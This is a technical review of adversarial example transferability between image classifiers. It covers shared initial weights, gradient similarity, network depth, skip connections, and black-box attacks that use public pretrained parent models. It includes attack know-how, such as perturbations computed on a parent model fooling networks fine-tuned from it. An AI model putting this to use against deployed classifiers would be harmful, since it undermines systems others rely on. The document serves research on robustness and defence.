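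Two networks in the same low-loss region can still compute different functions. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that the two copies classified differently. For ordinary networks, this number stayed about the same whether the copies split before or after the barrier disappeared. For pruned networks, which had most of their weights removed, the number was lower after a later split. Pruned ResNet-20 copies disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 images when they split at step 0 and about 350 when they split at step 1,000. Some of that drop is due to higher accuracy, since two networks that make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to disagree.

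Summers and Dinneen found a similar lack of effect when they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the data order or another source of randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the beginning. But variation in accuracy is a crude measure, because two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) give better support for the premise in *Deep Ensembles*. They varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that the starting weights affected predictions more. Summers and Dinneen found the two equally important. The learning rate may explain the conflict, because Fort and colleagues found that data order mattered more at higher rates. Their main experiments used Adam with a rate of 0.0016, while Summers and Dinneen used gradient descent with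 a peak rate of 0.4. Na and colleagues used gradient descent with a rate of 0.1, so their setup is closer to Summers and Dinneen's.

Fort and colleagues also showed that networks with similarly low loss can compute different functions. They connected independently trained networks by curved paths through weight space. Accuracy stayed almost constant along these paths, but the predictions changed considerably.

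Predicted labels may be too coarse to show the benefit of a shared start. Kwok and colleagues instead compared activations in a late layer, using a version of CKA. The later they changed the weights, and the smaller the change, the more similar the final activations were. Networks with low barriers between them also had similar activations. Shared early training therefore seems to make networks more alike internally, even where the number of disagreements between their predicted labels hardly changes.

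### Similar functions with different slopes

Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Training compares a network's outputs on particular images with their labels, so it constrains the values at those images much more than the slopes.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed a case in which some slopes never change. Their network has m hidden units and computes

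N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

Training adjusts the first-layer weights wᵢ and leaves the output weights uᵢ fixed. Suppose that all images lie in a flat subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, so that ℓ directions are perpendicular to every image. Each update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training images and therefore also lies in P. The part of wᵢ outside P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its random starting value forever. At any image in P, the part of the input gradient outside P is

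Σ uᵢ · ŵᵢ, summed over the units with a positive input

Two such networks that started from different draws can agree on every possible image and still have unrelated gradients in these ℓ directions, like the two linear networks in the second section. If they started from the same draw, they have the same ŵᵢ, and their gradients outside P differ only where different units are active.

This inherited part can be large. With k active units, its length is almost always at least √(kℓ / 2md), which is about 0.35 when half the units are active and half the directions lie outside P. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small step outside P can change the network's answer. The step follows the sum of ŵᵢ over units with negative output weights minus the sum over units with positive ones, or the reverse, depending on the network's original answer. Training affects this direction only through that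 answer. The same direction therefore works against every network trained from the same starting weights, whatever the data order, provided the step is long enough for each.

The proof covers only narrow networks, since it requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d). In CIFAR10, 216 of 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance. Even if the other 2,856 contained no variance, the guarantee would apply only to networks with at most eight hidden units. The bound on the gradient has no such limit on width.

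Ordinary training also erases much of what a network inherits in this way. Melamed and colleagues showed that a penalty on large weights, or smaller starting weights, makes the network more robust outside P. Na and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 with a momentum of 0.9. At their initial learning rate, each step multiplies a weight that receives no other signal by about

1 − 0.1 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9999

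After 48,000 steps at that rate, less than 1% of its starting value remains. Their networks are also convolutional. The first layer processes small patches from all over the image, and these patches probably vary in nearly every available direction, so nearly all the weights get a training signal.

*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) measured how much sharing starting weights affects the input gradients of trained ResNet18 networks. Across many networks, μ is the average gradient for an image and σ is the standard deviation of each pixel's gradient. The signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖ averaged 0.694 when the networks had different starting weights and 0.830 when they all had the same ones.

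These ratios can be converted into approximate cosine similarities. Treat each network's gradient as μ plus an independent deviation. The product of two networks' gradients then averages ‖μ‖², and the squared length of one gradient averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so

cosine ≈ SNR² / (1 + SNR²)

The result is about 0.33 for different draws and 0.41 for a shared draw. This is the most direct evidence that sharing a raw random draw, with no shared training, makes input gradients more alike, but the effect is small. The choice of optimizer matters at least as much. In the main experiment, which trained 30 networks with Adam, the ratio was 0.59. With plain gradient descent it was 0.79, which raises the implied cosine from 0.26 to 0.38 without any shared start. The gradients are of the network's raw class scores, whereas an attacker would usually follow the gradient of the loss.

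### Paths that separate and paths that rejoin

A small initial difference between two networks can grow or disappear over the steps of an iterative attack. For example, an attack might change the pixels of a three-pixel image by a, b and c. At the clean image, network A has the input gradient (−4, 3, 0.5) and network B has (−4, 3, −0.5). These gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and differ only in the sign of the third component, for a pixel that has little effect on either network.

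Adding either c² or 2bc to both losses doesn't change their gradients at the clean image. With ε = 2 and steps of size 1, the attacks proceed as follows for each term.

| Step | A, with either term | B, with c² | B, with 2bc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (−2, 2, 2) | (−2, 2, −2) | (−2, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, 2, 2) | (−2, 2, −2) | (−2, 2, 1) |
| 4 | (−2, 2, 2) | (−2, 2, −2) | (−2, 2, 2) |

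With c², moving the third pixel in either direction makes it more rewarding to continue in that direction. The two attacks' paths stay apart, and their final perturbations have a correlation of 0.5. With 2bc, raising the second pixel makes it rewarding to raise the third, so network B's attack reverses its first move and the two perturbations end up identical. One-step attacks at ε = 2 would have produced perturbations with a correlation of 0.5 in both versions, so the extra steps can make perturbations more alike.

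In the first section's toy example, however, the attack paths of two networks separated at the third step even though their gradients at the clean image were identical. An iterative attack depends on both the gradient at the clean image and how it changes within the budget. Shared starting weights help transfer most if they preserve both.

Na and colleagues found some evidence that paths can rejoin in real networks. They perturbed each image in two ways, with FGSM and with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, and compared the gradients at the two perturbed images. The two gradients stayed highly correlated even at large ε, although both differed considerably from the gradient at the clean image. Different first steps can therefore lead to points with similar gradients. But they compared gradients within a single network, and testing the third premise would require comparing gradients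 along the paths of two networks.

In networks with one-step adversarial training, the gradient at the clean image is a particularly poor predictor of gradients farther from it, so two such networks could have similar gradients at the clean image and still produce unrelated iterative perturbations. Na and colleagues found a high correlation between the iterative perturbations of networks with shared starting weights, which suggests that those networks had similar gradients over much of the allowed perturbation range.

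### A simple model of an inherited gradient

A simple model shows how much a shared start could add. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Write each network's input gradient as

g = s + t

where s is inherited from the starting weights and t is learned. Suppose that s has squared length 1 and t has squared length 3, and that every inherited part is perpendicular to every learned part. The learned parts of two networks have a correlation of 0.4 because both networks learned from the same data. Each gradient then has squared length 4.

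If the networks share a start, they have the same s, and

cosine = (1 + 0.4 × 3) / 4 = 0.55

If they started separately, their inherited parts are perpendicular to each other, and

cosine = (0 + 0.4 × 3) / 4 = 0.30

If the second section's linear approximation holds and the perturbation's overall length is limited, a transferred one-step attack would keep 55% of its white-box effect in the first case and 30% in the second.

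The gap of 0.25 equals the inherited part's share of the squared length and does not depend on the correlation between the learned parts. If the model is right, measuring the gap therefore also estimates the inherited share. The table compares the illustration with two cases based on evidence.

| Case | Squared length, inherited : learned | Correlation of learned parts | Cosine, shared start | Cosine, separate starts |
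|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 : 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Fitted to Woerl and colleagues | 1 : 11 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gradient grows tenfold in training | 1 : 99 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The last row uses a result from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), which compares input gradients before and after training on four image datasets. The trained gradients were at least ten times as large as the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. Even if the whole initial gradient remained after training, it would make up at most 1% of the trained gradient's squared length and add at most 0.01 to the cosine.

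Starting from the same random draw of weights raised the correlation between the gradients of Woerl and colleagues' networks by about 0.08. If their gradients also grew tenfold during training, the original gradient would make up little of the final one, so direct inheritance could explain only a small part of this increase. The rest would have to come from the learned parts, which would be more alike when training begins from the same weights (a correlation of about 0.40 instead of 0.33). The random draw would then matter mostly through its effect on what a network learns.

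For a shared checkpoint, s is the checkpoint's gradient, which already contains learned patterns and could be a much larger part of the final gradient than a random draw's would. But BenShmuel found that independent networks align within the first few steps, so the gradients of two separate checkpoints would not be perpendicular. If their correlation were 0.4, the cosine for separate starts would rise to (0.4 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.40 and the gap would shrink to 0.15.

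### When training is close to linear

The sum s + t follows from theory when training changes the weights so little that the network's output is nearly linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ) · ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θⱼ

Here θ₀ is the starting weights. Differentiating both sides with respect to the pixels gives s + t, where s is the gradient of the untrained network and t is the gradient of everything training has added.

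Very wide networks come close to this, because so many weights act together that each needs to move only slightly. The neural tangent kernel then describes training completely. It is a function of two images that gives how much a training step that raises the output on one image also raises it on the other. In the limit of infinite width, this kernel stays constant during training and is the same for every random draw of starting weights. Separate networks would therefore learn in the same way and differ only because they began with different random functions.

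The assumption that s and t are perpendicular still fails somewhat in this limit. If the untrained network outputs 0.3 on a training image and the target is 1, training has to add 0.7. The learned part compensates for the inherited one at the training images, so s and t partly cancel.

Ordinary networks do not train linearly from a random draw, and loss barriers are evidence of this. If a network's outputs were linear in its weights over the whole region between two solutions, there could be no barrier between them. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss at a mixture of the two solutions could never exceed the weighted average of their losses. Frankle and colleagues found large barriers between ResNet-20 copies trained from the same draw, so the linear approximation does not hold for those networks.

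The approximation becomes more plausible after some shared training. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear kernel described training well once an initial chaotic phase had passed. The disappearance of barriers is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The model therefore describes networks that share a checkpoint, like those of Na and colleagues, better than it describes networks that share only random starting weights.

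Width helps in practice too. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a wide, shallow network was the most stable of the variants they tried, and they suspect this is because it is close to the linear regime. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, made this network even more stable but did not remove the barriers. Woerl and colleagues found that input gradients tended to vary less between wider networks.

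### Reordering the hidden units

The two-unit example in the previous section showed that reordering hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change a network's function or its perturbations. Suppose one network starts from randomly drawn weights and another starts from the same weights with the hidden units of each layer shuffled.

If both networks train on the same batches, every weight in the shuffled network receives the same update as its counterpart in the original. The two networks are therefore still reorderings of each other at the end of training, so a perturbation computed on one works equally well on the other.

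The shuffled network has exactly the same vulnerabilities as the original, even though its starting weights are about as far from the original ones as a fresh random draw would be. Wherever a unit has moved, we are comparing two independent sets of random numbers, so the expected squared distance between them is twice the expected squared length of one set, just as it is for two separate draws.

The single-weight experiments show the reverse: two starts are almost identical, but the trained networks end up on opposite sides of a barrier. The same would probably happen to the shuffled pair on real hardware, because reordering the units changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Summers and Dinneen found that changing the last bit of one weight is enough to make training reach a different solution.

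The distance between final weights, the measure Wiedeman and Wang used, is no more reliable. Frankle and colleagues found that this distance shrank smoothly as ordinary copies shared more training. It showed no visible change when the barrier vanished and was still far from zero afterwards. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, distance was closely related to barrier height for image classifiers but had little or no relationship to it for fine-tuned language models.

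Barriers can be misleading in the same way. Mixing a network's weights with those of its shuffled copy averages units that do different things, so the mixed network generally performs badly even though the two originals compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues checked whether this explained their results by searching for the reordering that best matched one network to the other, but applying it did not lower the barriers. A better search might find a reordering that does, but their finding suggests that the copies had come to compute different functions.

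Reordering does matter to an attacker who can change a network's internal activations, as rotating the representation did in the previous section. Suppose two hidden units feed an output with weights 3 and −1. Adding (3, −1) to their activations raises the output by 3 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 10. In a copy with the units swapped, the weights are −1 and 3, so the same addition changes the output by (−1) × 3 + 3 × (−1) = −6, which is the wrong direction for the attacker.

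*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves a general version of this. One network outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of H internal activations. A second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function, and every attack on the input transfers perfectly. An attack that adds δ to the activations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the best such attack on the first network has an effect on the second whose ratio to its effect on the first has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√H, or about 0.04 with 512 activations. Shuffling the units is the case where Q only reorders the list.

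The same paper tests the idea on ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10 with different random seeds. For 20 images of one class, the experimenters searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked on other networks about as often as on the source network, or slightly less often. Activation perturbations rarely transferred, except at the first layer tested, where some did. Even that is surprising if different seeds put the units in unrelated orders. The paper's only explanation is a tentative one, that early layers have diverged less.

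Results for language models were similar. Attacks that added learned vectors to a model's internal input almost never succeeded on other models of the same width, though they could transfer between models with closely aligned representations. Text attacks computed on two vision-language models succeeded on 14 others at rates from 0% to 100%.

None of these experiments compared networks with the same starting weights, but the theory predicts that a shared start could greatly help attacks on internal activations, because it gives each unit the same initial role in both networks. It would help attacks on images only if it made the two trained functions more alike at the images and within the perturbation budget around them, because these attacks gain nothing from having the units in the same order.

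## How depth changes the correlation

In Na and colleagues' experiment, perturbations from pairs of ResNets with different starting weights were less correlated at 110 layers than at 56, while those from pairs with the same starting weights stayed highly correlated. The paper reports these correlations only as curves, but its accuracy tables show how transfer changes between 20 and 110 layers.

### From 20 to 110 layers

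The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR10 networks under an iterative attack at ε = 16. The source and target networks have the same depth but different starting weights. The second number in each cell comes from repeating the experiment with the roles of the two groups of networks swapped.

| Source | 20 layers | 110 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 28.5%, 25.3% | 73.2%, 72.7% |
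| Standard | 55.8%, 61.2% | 70.5%, 80.5% |

At 20 layers, an adversarially trained source lowers the target's accuracy by about 32 percentage points more than a standard source does. At 110 layers, this advantage averages about 3 points, and in one of the two tests the standard source lowers accuracy slightly more. Transfer between networks trained with pivot loss weakens similarly with depth. An attack from one such network on another leaves 36.1% accuracy at 20 layers and 72% to 79% at 110.

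Deeper targets may be harder to fool, whichever source the attacker uses. That could explain part of the change, since the standard source also became about 17 points less effective. But the adversarially trained source became about 46 points less effective against the same targets, so target robustness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A better source could still fool the deep targets. Na and colleagues also attacked them from 110-layer networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds one-step perturbations computed on other, pretrained networks. These attacks reduced the targets' accuracy to 27.9% in one test and 49.3% in the other, even though these sources also had different starting weights from the targets. Ordinary one-step adversarial training seems to produce a poor source at this depth.

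The sample is very small. Swapping roles changed the standard source's result by 10 points at 110 layers, so a 3-point advantage cannot be distinguished from no advantage. The 46-point loss is much larger than that variation. Na and colleagues report no accuracies for 110-layer networks with a shared start, so it is unknown whether the high correlation between these networks also preserves transfer. They also do not report transfer between two standard 110-layer networks.

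### Degrees of freedom

Na and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to the fact that larger networks have more degrees of freedom, so adversarially trained ones tend to end up in different states. This can't be the full explanation, because the networks with a shared start had just as many degrees of freedom. They also had different loss functions, which would tend to make them diverge further. The shared 10-epoch checkpoint must already have settled much of what determines their perturbations. In the previous section's simple model, the inherited part would have to make up a larger share of the gradient in deeper networks.

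The explanation also equates depth with size. A 20-layer ResNet of this design has 9 residual blocks and a 110-layer one has 54, so the deeper network has roughly six times as many weights. If having more weights reduced transfer, making a network wider should reduce it too.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with a ResNet and a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The wider network had the same depth but about a hundred times as many weights, because most of its layers had ten times as many inputs and outputs. The source and target networks had the same kind of training and independent starting weights. The table gives the target's accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack at ε = 8.

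| Training | Narrow → narrow | Wide → narrow | Narrow → wide | Wide → wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| One-step adversarial | 40.3% | 26.8% | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial | 57.7% | 65.2% | 72.1% | 64.2% |

Mądry and colleagues conclude that greater capacity reduces transfer, mainly because the PGD-trained networks' accuracy under the transferred attack rose from 57.7% for the narrow network to 64.2% for the wide one. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 79.4%). The transferred attack lowered accuracy by about 22 points for the narrow pair and 23 for the wide pair. These drops are 67% and 62% of the white-box attack's effect, so widening reduced transfer only slightly.

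For the other two kinds of training, widening both networks increased transfer. The accuracy of the networks with one-step adversarial training, which are the closest to Na and colleagues' networks, fell from 40.3% to zero. The zeros need some caution, because a white-box attack with the same number of steps left the wide standard network with 4.1% accuracy, and a transferred attack should not normally be stronger than a white-box one. Still, wide sources were more effective than narrow ones against narrow targets too.

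Mądry and colleagues also compared input gradients on MNIST, again changing width and not depth. They trained a convolutional network twice from different starting weights, then did the same for a network with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer. They describe the standard networks' gradients for the same image as somewhat correlated. Doubling the filters made transferred attacks only slightly less effective. One-step adversarial training made the two networks' gradients much less correlated and transferred attacks much less effective.

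A hundredfold increase in weights therefore affected transfer between PGD-trained networks less than a sixfold increase did in Na and colleagues' experiment, and sometimes in the opposite direction. The budgets and training methods differ, but the number of weights explains the loss of correlation poorly. Woerl and colleagues found that input gradients vary less between wider networks, which also suggests that depth and width have different effects.

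### Source depth and target depth

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained fully connected MNIST networks of different depths, all with 500 units in each hidden layer. They attacked each network with FGSM examples generated on the others at ε = 40.

| Hidden layers in source | Success on networks of other depths |
|---|---|
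| 0 | 62.9% to 64.4% |
| 2 | 48.3% to 52.9% |
| 4 | 43.1% to 47.3% |
| 8 | 29.0% to 31.2% |

Transfer depends heavily on the source's depth and hardly at all on the target's. This is more evidence that deeper targets being harder to fool doesn't fully explain Na and colleagues' result. However, the attack had only one step, and a deep network's gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide even for attacking that network. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that white-box FGSM became weaker as depth increased from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Deep sources might therefore transfer poorly because their one-step perturbations are weak, rather than because their vulnerabilities are unusual.

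Transfer of iterative attacks between standard ImageNet networks doesn't generally decline with depth. When Wu, Wang and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with ten-step PGD at ε = 16, perturbations made on ResNet-18 succeeded 23.2% of the time and those made on ResNet-152 succeeded 26.6% of the time. The success rate was higher from DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, and rose from 30.7% with 121 layers to 36.0% with 201. In Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests at ε = 15, iterative perturbations transferred between DenseNets with 121 and 161 layers 74% to 79% of the time.

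The best source depth also depends on the target. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that shallow ResNets were better sources against VGG19, a relatively shallow network, and that deeper ones tended to be better against deep targets. They suspect that networks of similar depth have more in common. In Na and colleagues' comparison, the source and target always had the same depth, so a difference in depth can't explain the loss of transfer.

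Deeper and shallower targets can differ very little in vulnerability. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, describe shallower targets as generally more vulnerable, citing VGG16 and VGG19. PGD perturbations from a ResNet-50 fooled VGG16 on 45.0% of images and VGG19 on 43.5%, but at least two of the stronger attacks from that source fooled VGG19 slightly more often.

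Na and colleagues studied only ResNets, and other families may behave differently. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, reports that perturbations from VGG networks transferred unusually well to other families, but those from Inception v2 did not transfer well to VGG. Families differ in design as well as depth, so comparing networks across them does not isolate the effect of depth.

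### Shattered gradients

In a very deep network, the gradients at two different inputs can be almost unrelated. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analysed this in untrained networks. They assumed N units per layer, with half of the units active for each input and a quarter active for both. A gradient is a sum over all the paths through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With weights of variance 2/N, each additional layer multiplies

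- the variance of the gradient by (2/N) × (N/2) = 1
- the covariance between the two gradients by (2/N) × (N/4) = 1/2

After L layers, the correlation is 1/2ᴸ, which is below 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, slow this decline. In a ResNet without batch normalization (a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch), the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ for L blocks. With batch normalization, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√L. Deepening such a ResNet from 56 to 110 layers doubles the number of blocks, so the correlation would fall by about 30%.

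Shattering concerns the correlation between one network's gradients at two inputs. Before training, two networks with independent random weights have uncorrelated gradients at any depth, so shattering can't make them less correlated. In trained networks, however, the paths of two iterative attacks are more likely to separate when the gradient changes quickly from one point to the next. Deeper networks would then have less similar iterative perturbations.

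The same reasoning predicts some loss of correlation even with a shared start. Suppose two copies of a network still have the same weights, but only 99% of the active units in each layer of one copy are also active in the other. Balduzzi and colleagues' path-counting method then gives a correlation between their gradients of 0.99ᴸ without skip connections and 0.995ᴸ in a ResNet without batch normalization. The ResNet figure is 0.87 for 27 blocks and 0.76 for 54. Shattering is therefore compatible with high correlation between ResNets that share a start, but it predicts that this correlation should decrease with depth.

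Balduzzi and colleagues also measured input gradients in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR10. As depth increased, gradients at different images became unrelated much faster in networks without skip connections, while those of the 50-layer ResNet kept visible structure. They expect shattering to decrease during training, so it is a less certain explanation for trained networks. Repeating Na and colleagues' comparison of gradients at clean and perturbed images for 20, 56 and 110 layers would be a more direct test.

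### Random variation in the tangent kernel

The previous section's result that every random draw gives the same neural tangent kernel in the infinite-width limit applies to networks of fixed depth. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this is no longer true when depth grows along with width. For a fully connected ReLU network with d layers of width n, they showed that

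E[K²] / E[K]² ≈ exp(5d/n)

up to constant factors, where K is the kernel's value for an image paired with itself and E is the average over random draws. A ratio of 1 would mean no variation. The exponential is about 1.11 for 10 layers of width 500 and 1.65 for 50 layers of that width. If the 50 layers have width 5,000, it is only 1.05.

Deep, narrow networks whose starting weights were drawn separately would therefore begin to learn differently, and their perturbations could become less alike. Networks with the same starting weights would start with the same kernel at any depth. This matches both parts of Na and colleagues' result and explains why extra width might not reduce transfer the way extra depth does. But Hanin and Nica also proved that one training step changes the kernel more, on average, as depth increases relative to width, so networks with the same starting weights could still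 diverge later.

The formula doesn't apply directly to Na and colleagues' networks. For layers of unequal width, d/n becomes the sum of 1/n over the layers. The usual 110-layer CIFAR10 ResNet has 16, 32 or 64 filters per layer. If each filter counts as one unit, the sum is about 3.9 and the exponential exceeds 300 million. That much variation is implausible in a network that trains reliably. Hanin and Nica left convolutional and residual networks to future work and did not study adversarial perturbations.

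Later theory makes the kernel's statistics easier to calculate. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) computed first-order corrections for finite width, which matched sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. They also proved that ReLU networks have no such corrections when an image is paired with itself. This fits Hanin and Nica's formula, in which the average kernel doesn't depend on hidden-layer width, although the variation around that average does. No one has yet tested the link between kernel variation and perturbation correlation.

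### Skip connections

Skip connections give the gradient many routes through a network. If three residual modules have slopes a, b and c, the gradient through their blocks is

(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc

The term 1 is the route that uses only skip connections, and abc is the route through all three modules. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when they reduced the contribution of the longer routes. Their method multiplies each module's slope by a constant factor. A factor of 0.5, for example, halves a but divides abc by eight. The table gives success rates against Inception v3.

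| Source | Ordinary PGD | Module slopes halved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

They suggest that skip connections expose simple, low-level information that different networks share. The longer routes through a network would then contain more of what is specific to that network. A deeper network has many more long routes, so the gradients of two networks with different starting weights could become less alike as depth increases. Shared starting weights might keep the long routes similar too.

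The results only partly support this account. Halving the slopes helped ResNet-152 more than ResNet-50, which is expected if deeper networks have more network-specific gradient to suppress. But ordinary PGD transferred about equally well from all five ResNets, so any increase in network-specific gradient did not reduce transfer. These ResNets were standard networks used to attack a different architecture, whereas Na and colleagues' largest change was between adversarially trained ResNets.

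Halving the slopes should help less when source and target share their starting weights, because the longer routes would then be useful to the attacker too. Neither Wu, Wang and colleagues nor Wang, Mo and colleagues tested this, though the latter extended the method to vision transformers and to networks with parallel paths of different lengths. It raised PGD's success against VGG16 from 16.3% to 21.0% with a ViT-B source, and from 29.7% to 45.4% with Inception v3, which has no skip connections. The benefit therefore seems to come from favouring short routes in general rather than skip connections in particular.

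### Depth in newer networks

Adversarially trained sources keep their advantage in some deep networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks from adversarially trained sources transferred better than attacks from standard ones, both within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the ImageNet comparison by Wang and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50 was far more vulnerable to attacks from other robust networks than to attacks from a standard ResNet-50. The loss of this advantage at 110 layers may therefore be specific to one-step adversarial training or to the networks that Na and colleagues trained.

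A shallower source can still be better. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) used eleven target networks to test an attack that combines gradients from transformed copies of an image. ResNet-18 was a better source than ResNet-101 for at least seven of the targets, including the transformer Swin.

Klause and Bunzel found that complex convolutional networks such as DenseNet had less similar internal representations, yet complex networks were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. Even if greater depth makes representations less alike, a defender could not conclude from that alone that attacks will transfer less often. None of these newer comparisons varied depth separately for networks with shared and different starting weights.

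## What shared starting weights mean for black-box attacks

A black-box attacker rarely knows the random weights from which a deployed network's training began. However, many developers fine-tune public pretrained models, and an attacker who downloads the same model has the target's starting weights. Perturbations computed on a public model often fool networks fine-tuned from it.

### What an attacker may know

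Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four assumptions about the attacker: whether the attacker can query the target while preparing the attack, how much the target's answers reveal, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful network. An answer may reveal only the predicted class, the scores of the top few classes or the scores of all classes.

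Classifying pretrained models by how much their training data overlap with the target's puts the target's parent (the pretrained model that the developer fine-tuned) in the same category as an unrelated network trained on the same data as the parent. Only the parent has the target's starting weights, so measuring how much those weights help an attacker requires putting the two models in separate categories.

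The table lists gains in attack success, in percentage points, when the source network matched the target in one respect. Kurakin and colleagues, Mamede and colleagues, and Na and colleagues measured these gains using iterative attacks.

| What the source matches | How an outsider could learn it | Networks tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Publications or a guess | Inception, ImageNet | 13 |
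| Training data | Public datasets | Deepfake detectors | 3 to 19 |
| Training method | Publications | ResNets, CIFAR10 | 27 to 36 at 20 layers, about 3 at 110 |
| Private checkpoint | A leak or inside access | 20-layer ResNets, CIFAR10 | 9 to 14 |
| Random starting weights | The seed and the exact code | None | Unknown |

Only the two ResNet rows are directly comparable, because the other experiments used different datasets, budgets and measures. At 20 layers, matching the training method helped an attacker more than sharing a checkpoint did. A published training method is also much easier to obtain than a private checkpoint.

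Keeping the random seed private probably gives little protection against black-box attacks. Woerl and colleagues' results imply that, in the linear approximation and with a limit on the perturbation's overall length, a transferred one-step attack would keep about 41% of its white-box effect if the two networks had the same random starting weights, and 33% if they didn't. To reach the higher figure, the attacker would need both the seed and the code that turns it into weights.

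### Perturbations from the parent model

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an attacker who has the parent but doesn't know what task the developer fine-tuned it for. They used ImageNet photographs to compute universal perturbations, each a single pattern added to every image, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 on the 0–255 scale). They then tried the perturbations on networks fine-tuned for ten other tasks, such as recognizing cars, pets, food and house numbers.

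| Parent | Average error on the ten tasks | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.3% | 77.7% |

The error rates behind these averages differ widely between tasks. For ResNet-101, the error was 94% on cars but only 11% on house numbers and 15% on CIFAR10. All these error rates are unfiltered.

The attack makes the first layers respond much more strongly than usual. Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning changes early layers less than later ones, so a perturbation that disrupts the early layers is more likely to keep working after fine-tuning. A simple version fooled the pretrained ResNet-101 on 37% of ImageNet images and the models fine-tuned from it on 67% of their own images. Another attack, which targeted the pretrained model's predictions, fooled that model on 95% of images and the fine-tuned models on 59%. An attacker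 therefore can't use a perturbation's success on the pretrained model to judge how well it will transfer.

More fine-tuning did not protect the target. On STL10, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals, one network classified 55% of perturbed images correctly after 5 epochs and 29% after 19, while its accuracy on clean images rose by less than 2 points. In vision-language models, by contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that transfer declined with further training. The STL10 network may have become more fragile in general.

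In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more information by including the images to be attacked. Their iterative attack computes a separate perturbation for each image, using the parent's internal representation instead of its predictions. At ε = 10, its average success rate across three pretraining methods, three fine-tuning methods and ten datasets was above 90%.

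Their results also limit how widely Ban and Dong's account of the early layers applies. In vision transformers, the most vulnerable layers were 1 to 3 after pretraining with MAE, 7 to 9 with DINO, and 11 and 12 with AugReg. Ban and Dong's focus on early layers suited their transformer, which was also pretrained with MAE. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods that add or adjust only a few parameters left networks more vulnerable than full fine-tuning did. These methods leave most inherited weights unchanged, so the finding is consistent with the vulnerability lying in those weights.

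### What the parent's weights are worth

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, compared the value of having the parent's weights with that of knowing how the developer fine-tuned them. They made 352 classifiers from 21 families of public models, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. Each classifier served as a target for source classifiers with the same parent, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. The sources differed in whether they matched the target's dataset, its fine-tuning technique and the depth of its new classifier.

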